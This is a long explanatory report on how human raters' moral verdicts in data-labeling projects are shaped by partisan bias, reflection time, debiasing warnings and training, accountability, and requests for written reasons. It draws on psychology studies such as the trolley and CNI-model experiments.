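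### When extra time is worth paying for

Making raters wait an extra 35 seconds on each of 10,000 labels adds about 97 hours of paid work. People in the kidney studies often answered in around ten seconds, so the same money could buy about 35,000 more answers to questions like theirs. For simple questions, asking the close calls again is a better use of the budget.

Extra time makes more sense when raters could easily miss a relevant fact, such as when two kidney patients differ on nine features or a chatbot's reply contains a subtle medical error. The project should let raters reread the case rather than rely on memory. It could also ask a factual question before the moral one, such as which patient has waited longer. A correct answer is some evidence that the rater has read the case, which a forced wait doesn't provide.

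Careless answering is another good reason to slow raters down. In their four studies, Kahane and colleagues excluded 122 of 1,021 participants, about 12%, because they didn't finish, failed an attention check or completed the survey too quickly. A short minimum time stops people from clicking through without reading, although they can still look at something else while they wait. The project shouldn't treat every slow answer as thoughtful, however, since people in the kidney studies were slower when they departed from their usual choices.

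Researchers also need to vary the wording and order of the cases, even if they give raters more time. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman made philosophers wait before answering and told them to think carefully, wording and order still affected their judgments about as much as before.

A project that is unsure whether to impose a delay can try it on a random half of its raters. It can then compare how accurately the two groups answer factual questions about the cases, how often they contradict themselves when asked the same question again, and how many outcome-based verdicts they give. If the delay makes raters more accurate or consistent, it may be worth the extra time. If it changes only the number of outcome-based verdicts, the project has no evidence that the delay improves the labels.

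## When reflection strengthens the side a rater already takes

If extra time to think moves liberal raters one way and conservative raters the other, it can change the labels while leaving the average verdict the same. Psychologists often explain such splits by motivated reasoning, or reasoning toward a conclusion that a person already wants to reach.

Suppose a rater has to judge whether a governor was wrong to redraw voting districts in his own party's favor. She supports his party and hopes the answer is no. She looks for reasons on his side first, remembers that the other party has done the same thing, and accepts this as a defense without much thought. When a reason against him occurs to her, such as that some votes will now count for less, she searches for a flaw in it and finds one. After a minute she has several arguments for the governor and an answer to every argument against him,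 so she is more confident than when she started. A rater from the other party can go through the same steps and become equally sure that the governor was wrong. Both may believe they weighed the two sides fairly.

### Haidt's account and its critics

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that most moral reasoning comes after the verdict. On his account, people judge by quick intuition and then reason like a lawyer defending a client. His best-known evidence comes from people's responses to a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people call this wrong, but the story rules out the harms they usually mention. Some then admit they have no reason but keep their verdict, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

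Critics reply that these people do have reasons. McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, describe how Edward Royzman and colleagues asked participants whether they really believed that the sex would have no bad consequences, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. Only four of 53 participants condemned the siblings without accepting either kind of reason, and three of those four changed an answer when the researchers pointed out the inconsistency. McHugh and colleagues object that people may accept a reason somebody offers them even if it had nothing to do with their verdict. When they counted a reason only if participants had both mentioned it themselves and accepted it, they found dumbfounding again.

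Ng and colleagues found that thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms. If reasons were only afterthoughts, thinking about them should have little effect on verdicts, so Haidt's account must be incomplete. For a labeling project, the narrower question of whether raters' politics affects the principles they apply matters most.

### Principles that change with the victim

In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter when people consider harming someone for a greater good. 87% said race should not matter, and 87% said the same about nationality.

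The researchers then gave 88 students a version of the footbridge case in which someone throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. Half read that Tyrone Payton died to save members of the New York Philharmonic, and the others read that Chip Ellsworth III died to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students judged the act and rated general principles, such as whether it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save more people. Liberals gave more outcome-based answers when Chip died than when Tyrone did, while more conservative students' answers did not reliably differ. A lifeboat case in which only the victim's name changed produced the same pattern among 176 people. Of the participants asked, 92% said that a victim of another race would not have changed their answers.

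Conservatives were the inconsistent ones in a case about war. Another 144 students read about an attack in Iraq whose planners expected, but did not intend, to kill civilians. Conservatives accepted the attack more readily when Americans carried it out and Iraqis died than when insurgents carried it out and Americans died. Liberals showed no reliable difference. But the two versions also had different attackers, and a conservative who thought the American side was in the right could consider that difference relevant.

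In a further experiment, 38 students judged both the Tyrone and the Chip versions of the footbridge case. Their two sets of answers were almost identical (r = 0.98), and all said that race should not count. Yet liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject both sacrifices, while those who read about Chip first were more willing to accept both. The name they read first apparently influenced both verdicts, and the students' wish to be consistent hid its influence.

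These samples were small, and several of the results only just reached statistical significance. The analysis of the 38 students also seems to treat each person's two nearly identical answers as separate evidence, which makes the result look stronger than it is. The experiments are good reason to check a set of labels for this bias, but a project can't use them to predict how large the bias will be.

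### Reading reasons after deciding

If raters apply their principles selectively, showing them the other side's reasons might help, but perhaps only a little. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), people chose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their own choice, for the other option or for both, and then chose again. People who read only opposing reasons switched slightly more often than people who read only supporting ones. Most people kept their first choice whichever reasons they read, and they rated the reasons that supported it more favorably.

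In *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure with 3,001 people and five political issues, including fracking and animal testing, that are less heated than gun control or the death penalty. Participants read eight reasons for their position, eight against it or all 16. Again, most kept their position, and in many cases they became more confident after reading both sides. A project that shows raters a balanced list of reasons therefore shouldn't take a rise in confidence as a sign that the labels have improved.

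Rating your own side's reasons more highly isn't necessarily a bias. Someone who cares a lot about animals will oppose animal testing and also find arguments about suffering stronger. The 2019 study controlled for how much people already knew and whether they had come across each reason before, and the pattern remained. But those controls don't remove differences in people's values.

Coppock (2019) is more optimistic, arguing in *Persuasion in Parallel* that persuasive information moves people on both sides in the same direction and by about the same amount. If so, new information would usually leave the gap between liberal and conservative raters about as wide as before.

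### Whether better reasoners divide more

Defending a conclusion takes skill, so people who reason well might be more partisan than others. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 1,111 American adults. Some saw results from an invented study of a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers presented as results from a study of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. They had to say whether the cream or the ban had made things better or worse.

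Participants who compared totals instead of rates got the wrong answer. For example, suppose that crime fell in 200 of 300 cities with a ban and in 80 of 100 cities without one. More cities improved with the ban, but the share that improved was lower, at 67% compared with 80%. Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer.

People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem whatever their politics. On the handgun problem, their skill helped mainly when the right answer suited their side. They were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their side than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for people who were worse with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill to check the table carefully only when a first glance suggests an unwelcome answer.

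Later studies have mostly not supported this conclusion. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, tested about 3,000 people and found no general tendency for more numerate people to be more divided by ideology. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful independent replication, six failures and three studies with mixed results, including the 2021 study. Their own test covered five political topics and used 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, which one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable.

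Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. This advantage was the same for people who were good with numbers as for everyone else. On gun control, the original topic, the advantage was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, but the difference between the halves could be due to chance.

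Partisanship therefore affects how people read evidence, but being good with numbers doesn't seem to make this worse, so there is no strong reason here to avoid numerate raters. However, all of these experiments tested whether people could read a table, and skill could have a different effect on questions that have no right answer.

### The prior-belief explanation

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that many experiments in this field can't show that motivation is at work. In one common design, researchers describe the same study as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. But the two conclusions also differ in how well they fit what a participant already believes, and this can affect the participant's judgment of the study even if they don't care which conclusion is true.

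Suppose that someone is 90% sure that gun bans reduce crime, and thinks a new study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study reports the truth, and a worthless one reports each result half the time. If the study reports that bans reduce crime, the chance that it is sound becomes

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25)

or about 64%. If it reports the opposite, the chance becomes 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25), or about 17%. This person trusts identical methods almost four times as much when the result is congenial, and has made no mistake.

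The same problem affects another common design, in which researchers tell participants that one party or the other supports a policy. A voter who thinks her party usually judges policies well can treat its support as evidence that the policy is good.

Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by asking about beliefs and party separately. When Stagnaro and colleagues took account of prior beliefs, matching a person's politics still raised accuracy by 8.1 points, so beliefs did not explain most of the effect. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) asked 1,000 adults about guns and skin cream. More numerate people were more selective when grouped by prior attitude but not when grouped by political identity, which fits the prior-belief explanation better. Neither result is decisive, because a few survey questions measure beliefs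 only roughly.

A stronger design makes prior beliefs irrelevant. Each person first gives a number that they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. A source that may or may not be truthful then reports that the answer is higher or lower than that number. The person considers both reports equally likely to be true, so neither should make the source seem more truthful. Michael Thaler used this design in a 2024 experiment. His participants still trusted news more when it agreed with their party's views, according to Barron and colleagues (2025).

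The newest work also suggests that motivation plays some part. In 2026 Tyler Hubeny, Lea Nahon and Bertram Gawronski compared two explanations for partisan errors, the wish to protect an identity and differences in what partisans know. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, they concluded that a lack of facts does not fully explain the errors. Hubeny added that few interventions work against errors that come from motivation.

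The distinction matters for labeling projects because the remedies differ. If raters disagree about a policing tactic because they expect different consequences, case writers can state the consequences in the case. If raters are defending their side, more facts may help them defend it.

### Measuring the gap before and after

Suppose a project asks whether the governor's new districts are acceptable, both with and without a period of reflection:

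| | Before reflection | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal raters who accept | 60% | 64% |
| Conservative raters who accept | 40% | 36% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Gap | 20 points | 28 points |

Reflection has widened the gap by 8 points, but anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that reflection had no effect. The near-zero average effect of deliberation on sacrificial dilemmas could hide a similar change.

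Reflection can also widen the gap by reducing noise. If liberals' settled acceptance rate is 64% and conservatives' is 36%, and each answer has a 14% chance of being a slip, the two groups will appear to accept about 60% and 40% of the time. Reflection that removed every slip would then produce exactly the change in the table without strengthening anyone's bias. The project can check for this by repeating some questions in both conditions. If raters contradict themselves much less after reflection, at least part of the widening is probably real disagreement that noise had hidden.

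The project also needs enough raters. With 500 different people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the 8-point change is about 8.5 points, so the change could be due to chance. Asking each rater about many cases gives a more precise estimate than asking a single question.

### Swapped identities, principles first and hidden cues

The project can separate bias from honest disagreement by using matched cases that differ only in who benefits. For example, some raters read about a Democratic governor who redraws voting districts, and others read the same case with a Republican governor. If liberals accept the new districts 20 percentage points more often when the governor is a Democrat, but agree that the governor's party shouldn't matter, they are applying a double standard.

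Experiments show that this method can detect partisan bias. PsyPost's *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* describes one about a president who labels a political group as terrorists, which bars its members from office. The researchers randomly varied whether this helped the participant's party, hurt it or did neither. Democrats and Republicans both opposed the action more when it hurt their own party, and to about the same degree.

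Each rater should see only one version, because the students who judged both Tyrone and Chip made their second answer match their first. The versions also shouldn't differ in any other way that matters. "Chip Ellsworth III" sounds rich as well as white, and only 64% of the people who had to guess Tyrone's race said he was Black. Tappin and colleagues' objection also applies, since a rater may expect a Republican governor's map to have different effects from a Democrat's. Stating the map's effects in both versions reduces this problem.

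Swapping identities measures the bias, and using both versions equally keeps the designers' choice of party from biasing the labels, but each rater's verdict may still be partisan. To prevent that, the project can first ask about the principle, such as whether a governor may redraw districts to help his own party, before the rater knows whom her answer will favor. The evidence that this would work is indirect. The students in Uhlmann's study stuck closely to their first answers, which suggests that an early commitment would bind raters, but it would bind them just as firmly to a bad principle. Raters may also still picture a particular governor. The order of cases can affect which principles people endorse, so the principle should come before any related case.

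Hiding the party is simpler. PsyPost's *Experiments show political affiliation trumps fair play in moral evaluations* describes experiments in which even moderate liberals and conservatives judged people on the other side harshly, including people who had treated them kindly. Hiding the party should therefore prevent some unfair verdicts, although the experiments didn't test this in a labeling task. Raters can often guess the party from a name, a state or the policy itself, so the project should have a few raters guess it, and should rewrite the cases where they are usually right.

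A clearer presentation can help when the dispute is about data. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson reported in their 2023 conference poster, *Motivated Numeracy*, that people's ideological bias fell significantly when they saw a simplified version of a numerical problem. Yu and Opfer found that people were 75% more accurate with number lines than with tables, whether or not the topic was political.

None of these methods will work on a rater who thinks favoring her side is right. Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people sometimes feel justified in holding a morally desirable belief even when they think they lack evidence for it. If such a rater says that the governor's party should matter, she has revealed a disagreement about the standard, and hiding the governor's party from her would only conceal that disagreement.

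## Training raters about bias and asking them to consider the opposite

A project that can't hide the governor's party can try to make its raters less partisan. It can warn them about the bias, train them to avoid it, or ask them to consider the other side before each answer. People often call all three debiasing, but a rater has to do something quite different for each.

A warning about bias takes a few seconds to read. Before the first case, the rater might see: "People tend to judge politicians from their own party more leniently. Please don't let a governor's party affect your verdict."

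Training adds practice and feedback. The rater might judge 20 cases and then read: "You accepted the new districts in eight of ten cases when the governor belonged to your party, but in only four of ten when he didn't. The cases were otherwise the same." She would then judge another 20.

In the consider-the-opposite method, every case comes with an instruction to the rater, such as "Before you answer, think of the strongest reason for the verdict you're inclined to reject." Another version uses a question, such as "Would you give the same answer if the governor belonged to the other party?" The question targets double standards directly, and the rater doesn't have to think up an argument to answer it.

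### Warning raters about a bias

Warnings seem to help only when they name the bias, and even then not much. Axt, Casola and Nosek (2019), in *Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias*, ran seven studies in which more than 7,000 people selected applicants for an honor society based on their academic records. The applicants also differed in attractiveness and in whether they belonged to the participant's own group. Asking participants to avoid one of these biases slightly reduced it (r = 0.095, or a d of about 0.19) but had almost no effect on the other (r = 0.006). Warnings that covered many biases, or mentioned bias without naming one, did not consistently reduce bias. Warning raters about partisan bias will therefore probably do little to reduce racial bias.

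*A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (Roy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) used a similar task to compare 30 short interventions designed by researchers around the world. More than 20,000 people took part over four rounds. Each judged 64 applicants from their grades, interview scores, recommendation letters and photos. Half of the applicants were slightly better qualified than the rest. In the second round, people who received no intervention judged 67.8% of applicants correctly and applied a lower standard to attractive ones. That difference implies that they accepted attractive applicants about four percentage points more often than equally qualified unattractive ones.

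Seven of the 30 interventions tried to make people aware of bias. One was an article about orchestras that audition musicians behind screens, and another explained why we notice other people's biases more easily than our own. None reliably reduced the favoritism, but six of the seven groups were slightly less biased than the control group, so a very small effect is possible. The contest rules barred any mention of attractiveness, which may be why these seven failed.

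Some researchers have tried warning crowd workers about bias. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) describes awareness reminders, which ask workers to reflect on how controversial a topic is and to watch for the influence of their own opinions. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, in *LimitBias!*, measured that influence by comparing workers' opinions on a topic with their labels for whether statements about it were biased. In a follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019), they found that workers with strong opinions, even experienced ones, tended to give biased labels, and that this bias could be reduced.

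Identifying slanted sentences differs from moral labeling. A worker can recognize that a sentence about abortion is slanted even if she agrees with it, so it makes sense to tell her to set her opinion aside. But asking a rater whether an abortion was wrong is asking for her opinion. If the project tells her to set it aside, she may only be able to guess what other people think.

A position paper in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* recommends using more debiasing methods from psychology in annotation work and sets out steps for testing which ones work. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* puts more of the responsibility on task designers, giving them 12 items to help find biases their tasks may trigger.

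### Training with practice and feedback

Training has worked better than warnings, at least on problems with right answers. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared a half-hour video with a detective game that took about an hour. Both taught people about three biases and how to avoid them. In the first experiment, these included confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what we already believe. The game also had players make decisions, gave them feedback on how biased those decisions were, and included practice problems. A second experiment used a new video and game about three other biases.

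The table shows how much people's bias scores fell compared with a test they took before the training.

| Training | Immediately afterwards | 8 weeks later (first experiment) or 12 weeks later (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

In the first experiment, people who had just watched the video recognized the biases better than those who had just played the game, scoring 69 out of 100 compared with 59. But the game players committed the biases less. A labeling project therefore shouldn't assume that raters who pass a quiz about bias will avoid bias in their judgments. Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests more than once.

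A later study, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), did include an untrained group, and tested people when they weren't expecting it. Business students were offered the first game and, in one of their regular classes, had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. The case made racing look attractive, but comparing two charts would have shown them that the engine would almost certainly fail. Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. That is a relative reduction of about 19%, although the paper's abstract gives 29%.

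Nothing in the class connected the case with the game, so the trained students were probably not trying to please anyone. But scheduling, rather than random assignment, determined who played first, and better students may have signed up earlier. The effect remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for grades and test scores, and when they compared only students who played within a few days of the class. Among trained students, 56.8% of those who had played up to 11 days earlier chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played 43 to 52 days earlier. This difference could be due to chance, but the second group had only 57 students, so the effect may well have faded somewhat.

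In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07, but not reliably more arguments against it. The training seems to have made them less eager to argue for the tempting option. But withdrawing was also the cautious choice, so we can't fully tell from one case whether the students reasoned better or were just more cautious. More cautious raters might approve of fewer sacrifices in trolley cases without judging the cases any better.

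Feedback can also make people more accurate without making them fairer. In one of the contest interventions, people practiced on 32 applicants and learned which of their choices were wrong. In the second round, they judged 69.2% of the real applicants correctly, slightly but reliably more than the control group. Their favoritism toward attractive applicants did not reliably fall. The practice reduced noise in their judgments but may not have reduced the bias.

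The game took students 80 to 100 minutes. In that time, a rater who takes ten seconds per question could answer roughly 500 more kidney questions. The training may be worth the time for someone who will label thousands of cases, but not for an online worker who will label 50.

### Considering the opposite

The classic evidence for this technique comes from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), which reported two experiments with 150 participants. In one, people with views on the death penalty evaluated new research about it. The researchers told some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. The second experiment dealt with first impressions, where someone who suspects that a stranger is outgoing may ask only about parties and never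 learn that he spends most evenings alone.

In both experiments, asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. People who think they are already being fair can follow the fairness instruction without changing anything, but considering the opposite gives them something specific to do. Materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable also reduced bias, so a project could build the technique into its cases. It could also have a language model supply the counterarguments, but the model would then also influence the verdict.

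Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that considering the opposite can reduce bias in experts too. They studied anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimate toward it. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less affected by it.

Asking for too many arguments can backfire. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker studied hindsight bias, the feeling that an event was bound to turn out as it did. They asked people to list either two or ten ways it could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten found the outcome more inevitable, apparently because they struggled to think of ten and took this as a sign that the alternatives were implausible. A rater asked for ten reasons in favor of the governor's new districts may similarly run out after three and conclude that there is little to say for him. One or two reasons are probably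 enough, but a project can test different numbers on small groups of raters.

Considering the opposite can also change the labels without removing any bias. Suppose that 70% of raters reject pushing the stranger off the footbridge and 30% approve, and that arguing the other side persuades one in ten raters in each group to switch. Of every 100 raters, seven would switch to approval and three to rejection, raising approval from 30% to 34%. On a case where 95% agree, the same rate of switching would reduce agreement to 86%. The technique therefore tends to push lopsided verdicts toward an even split, because more raters start on the larger side. A project should look at the switches in each direction separately before treating such a change as a correction.

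### Moral questions have no answer key

Morewedge and colleagues define bias as a systematic departure from objective standards such as facts, statistics or logic. Their game could correct players because its practice problems had right answers. But if a trainer tells a rater that she was wrong to reject the push, she learns the trainer's moral theory. She may then apply it consistently and agree more with raters who took the same training, but neither would show that her verdicts had improved.

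The contest has the same limitation. One of its most successful interventions gave people a simple rule for judging applicants, and accuracy in the second round rose to 80.3%. Favoritism toward attractive applicants also fell and was no longer reliably different from zero. The rule worked because the researchers had already decided how much each qualification should count. Researchers on a kidney project could tell raters to concentrate on features nearly everyone considers relevant, such as urgency and waiting time. But they couldn't tell raters how many years of life a year of waiting is worth without deciding part of the question for them.

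Feedback can still be useful if it uses the rater's own morality as the standard, as *Towards Enhancing Moral Agency through Subjective Moral Debiasing* proposes. Rachael, a rater who believes in racial equality, could judge pairs of matched job applications and then learn that she had favored the white applicants. The feedback wouldn't show her which applicant to hire in any particular case, and it would give a rater who thinks that race should count no reason to change their judgments.

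Projects can also train raters on the factual parts of a moral question. A rater who confuses a patient's chance of surviving with the expected length of survival will make mistakes whatever her values, and a trainer can correct her without taking a side.

There is little evidence that any of these techniques improves moral verdicts themselves. The death-penalty experiment tested how people evaluate research, and the honor society tasks had answers that the researchers fixed in advance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman came closer by using trolley and disease cases. They found that telling philosophers to weigh opposing arguments did not detectably reduce framing or order effects. Their participants only had to think about the arguments, so practice with personal feedback might still do better. But the result is a reason not to assume that an instruction that helps people evaluate research will also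 make their moral judgments more consistent.

### Overcorrection

A rater who has read that people favor their own party may become too hard on her own side. Psychologists have produced this kind of reversal in the laboratory. They exposed people to words for certain personality traits, then asked them to form an impression of someone in what seemed to be a separate study. Normally the words pulled people's impressions toward those traits. But when the researchers reminded people of the words before they formed an impression, the impressions shifted the other way.

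Matched cases can reveal overcorrection. Suppose that, before a warning about bias, liberal raters accept the new districts 60% of the time when the governor is a Democrat and 40% when he is a Republican. If the figures become 45% and 55% after the warning, the raters still apply a double standard, but it now favors the Republican.

An average can hide the problem, though. Suppose half of the raters favor their own party by 20 percentage points and the other half don't favor either party. A warning that moves everyone 10 points toward the other party reduces the average bias from 10 points to zero, but half of the raters still favor their own party by 10 points, and the other half now favor the other party by 10. The project can detect this by measuring each rater's bias on matched cases before and after the warning, and checking whether raters who started with no bias now have one. It could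 also warn only the raters who favor their own party.

For many moral questions, it isn't obvious when a correction has gone too far. Nearly everyone can agree that a governor's party should make no difference, so the target there is a gap of zero. But if a project warns raters that people are too squeamish about physical harm, nobody can say what level of approval for the push would show that the raters have become too willing to harm others.

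### Raters who give the answer they think is wanted

Paid raters have an incentive to please whoever approves their work, and a warning about a bias often reveals which answers the project's staff would prefer. Psychologists call it a demand effect when raters give those answers to please the staff. Some measures of bias are especially vulnerable to it. For example, the first detective game covered the bias blind spot, the belief that we are less biased than our peers. Players who had just learned about it could improve their scores by admitting to more bias, even if they judged nothing differently.

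Lord and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. The researchers say that telling people to be fair and unbiased put more pressure on them to do what the researchers wanted than telling them to consider the opposite. If people had merely been trying to please the researchers, the instruction to be fair should have worked at least as well.

A labeling project can run a similar check by giving random groups of raters opposite warnings. One group reads that people are often too reluctant to harm one person to save several, and the other reads that people are often too willing. If approval of the push rises in the first group and falls in the second, the labels depend on which warning the designers chose. Some raters may have found their warning convincing rather than merely obeyed it, but the project would still have no reason to prefer either set of labels.

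The project can also test whether the change lasts when nobody mentions bias. A few weeks later, raters could judge new matched cases as part of an unrelated task, preferably for a different requester. If they go back to favoring their own party, the warning probably changed what they reported more than how they judge. They may also have forgotten the warning, so the project should show it again to a random half of them to check. At the end, it can ask all raters what they think the designers hoped to find. If the labels changed only among those who guessed correctly, the project should keep the verdicts it collected before the warning.

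## Requiring raters to justify their verdicts in writing

A project can ask a rater to write down why she finds the governor's new districts acceptable, instead of warning her about partisan bias. If her only reason is that he belongs to her party, she may notice this and think again. Or she may come up with a better-sounding reason and keep her verdict.

The effect of requiring written reasons depends on how designers set up the task. They can ask for reasons before or after the verdict, and can tell raters in advance or surprise them with the request. They also decide who will read the reasons and how much the raters know about that reader's views.

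### Who will read the reasons

In psychology, accountability is the expectation of having to justify yourself to someone else. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviews 266 experiments on it. The most common finding is that accountability makes people take longer to decide, but extra time alone does little to change verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas.

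*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) examined when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Accountability helps mainly when people learn, before they judge, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. People who know the reader's views tend to adopt them, and people who have already taken a position look for arguments to defend it. Tetlock said in an interview (Beck, 2017, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that people who adopt an audience's views sometimes revert to their own once the audience has gone.

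Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested these reactions on 325 people. Participants gave their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and the death penalty, and wrote down their thoughts on each issue either before or after doing so. Some believed everything they wrote would stay confidential. The others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know.

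The researchers scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of the death penalty got a 1. Someone who thought that some crimes deserve death but worried about executing an innocent person got a 3. Opinions also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more liberal views.

| Expected listener | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
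|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

The most complex thoughts came from people who wrote them down before giving their opinions and didn't know the listener's views. Their average score was still 2.05, well below 3. Someone can also have complex thoughts and still reach a bad verdict. Among people who gave their opinions first, those who expected a conversation wrote simpler thoughts than those who didn't.

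Tetlock and colleagues were surprised to find that people moved toward a known listener's views only if they wrote before stating their own position. They suggest that these people tried to imagine how the listener saw the issue and ended up sharing some of that view. A project that asks for reasons before the verdict should therefore take particular care to hide the reader's views from raters. Asking for reasons after the verdict is less likely to bias the labels, but the reasons may then be little more than a defense of the verdict, so the project shouldn't treat them as a record of how the rater reached it.

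In paid work, it is difficult to hide the views of the staff who read the raters' reasons, because raters can guess those views from the guidelines, the worked examples and past complaints about labels. The project could instead tell raters at the start that other raters, with a wide range of views, will read their reasons.

A project also has to decide what raters are accountable for. Tetlock and Mellers's *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* compares judging intelligence analysts by how they reach their conclusions with judging them by whether their conclusions turn out to be right. The second method doesn't work for moral verdicts, because no later event shows whether they were right. A project could instead reward raters for agreeing with the majority, but that would encourage conformity. Judging raters' reasoning avoids this problem, although Tetlock and Mellers warn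 that people may then put their effort into looking rigorous.

Giving reasons doesn't reliably remove prejudice either. Carbone's *The Promise of Accountability* reports three experiments in which people judged a criminal suspect who was either white or from a racial minority. In two of them, some participants gave reasons in their own words, while others answered specific questions about which criteria they had used and how they had weighed them. Carbone found little evidence that either method reduced racial bias. The experiments were a weak test, though, because participants who gave no reasons didn't show the expected bias, and in one experiment they tended to treat the white suspect more harshly. Hall (2015) cites an older study that linked accountability to more stereotyping by age.

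### Separating norms, consequences and inaction

Few of these experiments asked about moral dilemmas. Ng, Luke and Gawronski did, using the CNI model, which is named after consequences, norms and inaction. A rater who refuses to kill one person to save five may be following a norm, may care little about the five, or may simply prefer to do nothing. The model is designed to separate these influences by using four versions of each case.

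*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a hospital director who has to decide what to do about a foreign student with a contagious virus. In two versions, the director can stop the virus from spreading by giving the student a drug that will kill her. In the other two, she will die unless the director lets her out of quarantine and sends her home for treatment, which may spread the virus. In each pair, the virus kills children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other. A norm against killing forbids giving her the drug, and a norm of saving lives requires sending her home. By varying how dangerous the virus is, the researchers can see whether people also respond to the consequences.

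The model describes each answer with three probabilities. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, the person chooses inaction with probability I. The chance that someone approves of giving the drug when the virus is deadly is therefore

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

since this person either follows the consequences or follows neither influence and happens to favor action. The other three versions have similar formulas, and researchers look for the values of C, N and I that best fit the answers to all four.

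### How thinking about reasons changed the verdicts

Ng and colleagues ran three experiments, with 165 American online workers, 249 students and 503 British online workers. Each participant judged 48 dilemmas (12 cases in four versions each). The researchers told some participants to trust their gut reactions and others to think about reasons that would justify their answers. They also told the second group that they would have to explain some answers at the end. In the first two experiments, the second group then explained five answers chosen at random.

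Sensitivity to norms, N, rose from 0.40 to 0.49 in the first experiment, from 0.56 to 0.62 in the second and from 0.61 to 0.67 in the third. In the third experiment, N was 0.59 in another group who thought about their gut reactions instead of reasons, so thinking in general doesn't explain the increase. Sensitivity to consequences rose reliably only in the second experiment, from 0.29 to 0.32, and the difference disappeared in the combined data from all three. The preference for inaction moved in opposite directions in the first two experiments and did not reliably change in the third or in the combined data.

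The table shows how often people approved of the action in the combined data.

| Type of case | Not thinking about reasons | Thinking about reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the action, benefits exceed costs | 41% | 39% |
| Norm forbids the action, costs exceed benefits | 15% | 13% |
| Norm requires the action, benefits exceed costs | 83% | 85% |
| Norm requires the action, costs exceed benefits | 56% | 58% |

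Approval fell by about two percentage points in cases where the norm forbids the action and rose by about two points in cases where the norm requires it. Each type makes up half of the cases, so the changes cancel out, and overall approval was 49% in both groups.

Most researchers use only dilemmas of the type in the first row, which includes the footbridge case. Asking for reasons did not significantly change approval in these dilemmas in any of the three experiments or in the combined data. Under the formula, if C is 0.26 and I is 0.54, raising N from 0.56 to 0.61 lowers approval only from 41% to 39%, a change that is easy to miss. A team that collected only ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, and labeled each answer as outcome-based or norm-based, would probably conclude that asking for reasons had no effect.

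The change is also small, at about two labels in every hundred, and it may not be an improvement. Ng and colleagues suggest that thinking about reasons may lead people to consider norms more deeply, or may make them worry about how their answers will look, since people tend to think better of those who follow norms. If the second explanation is right, participants were guessing what their audience would approve of without having been told its views. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, because only the people who thought about reasons expected to explain themselves. A project could test this by asking some raters to think of reasons that nobody will see.

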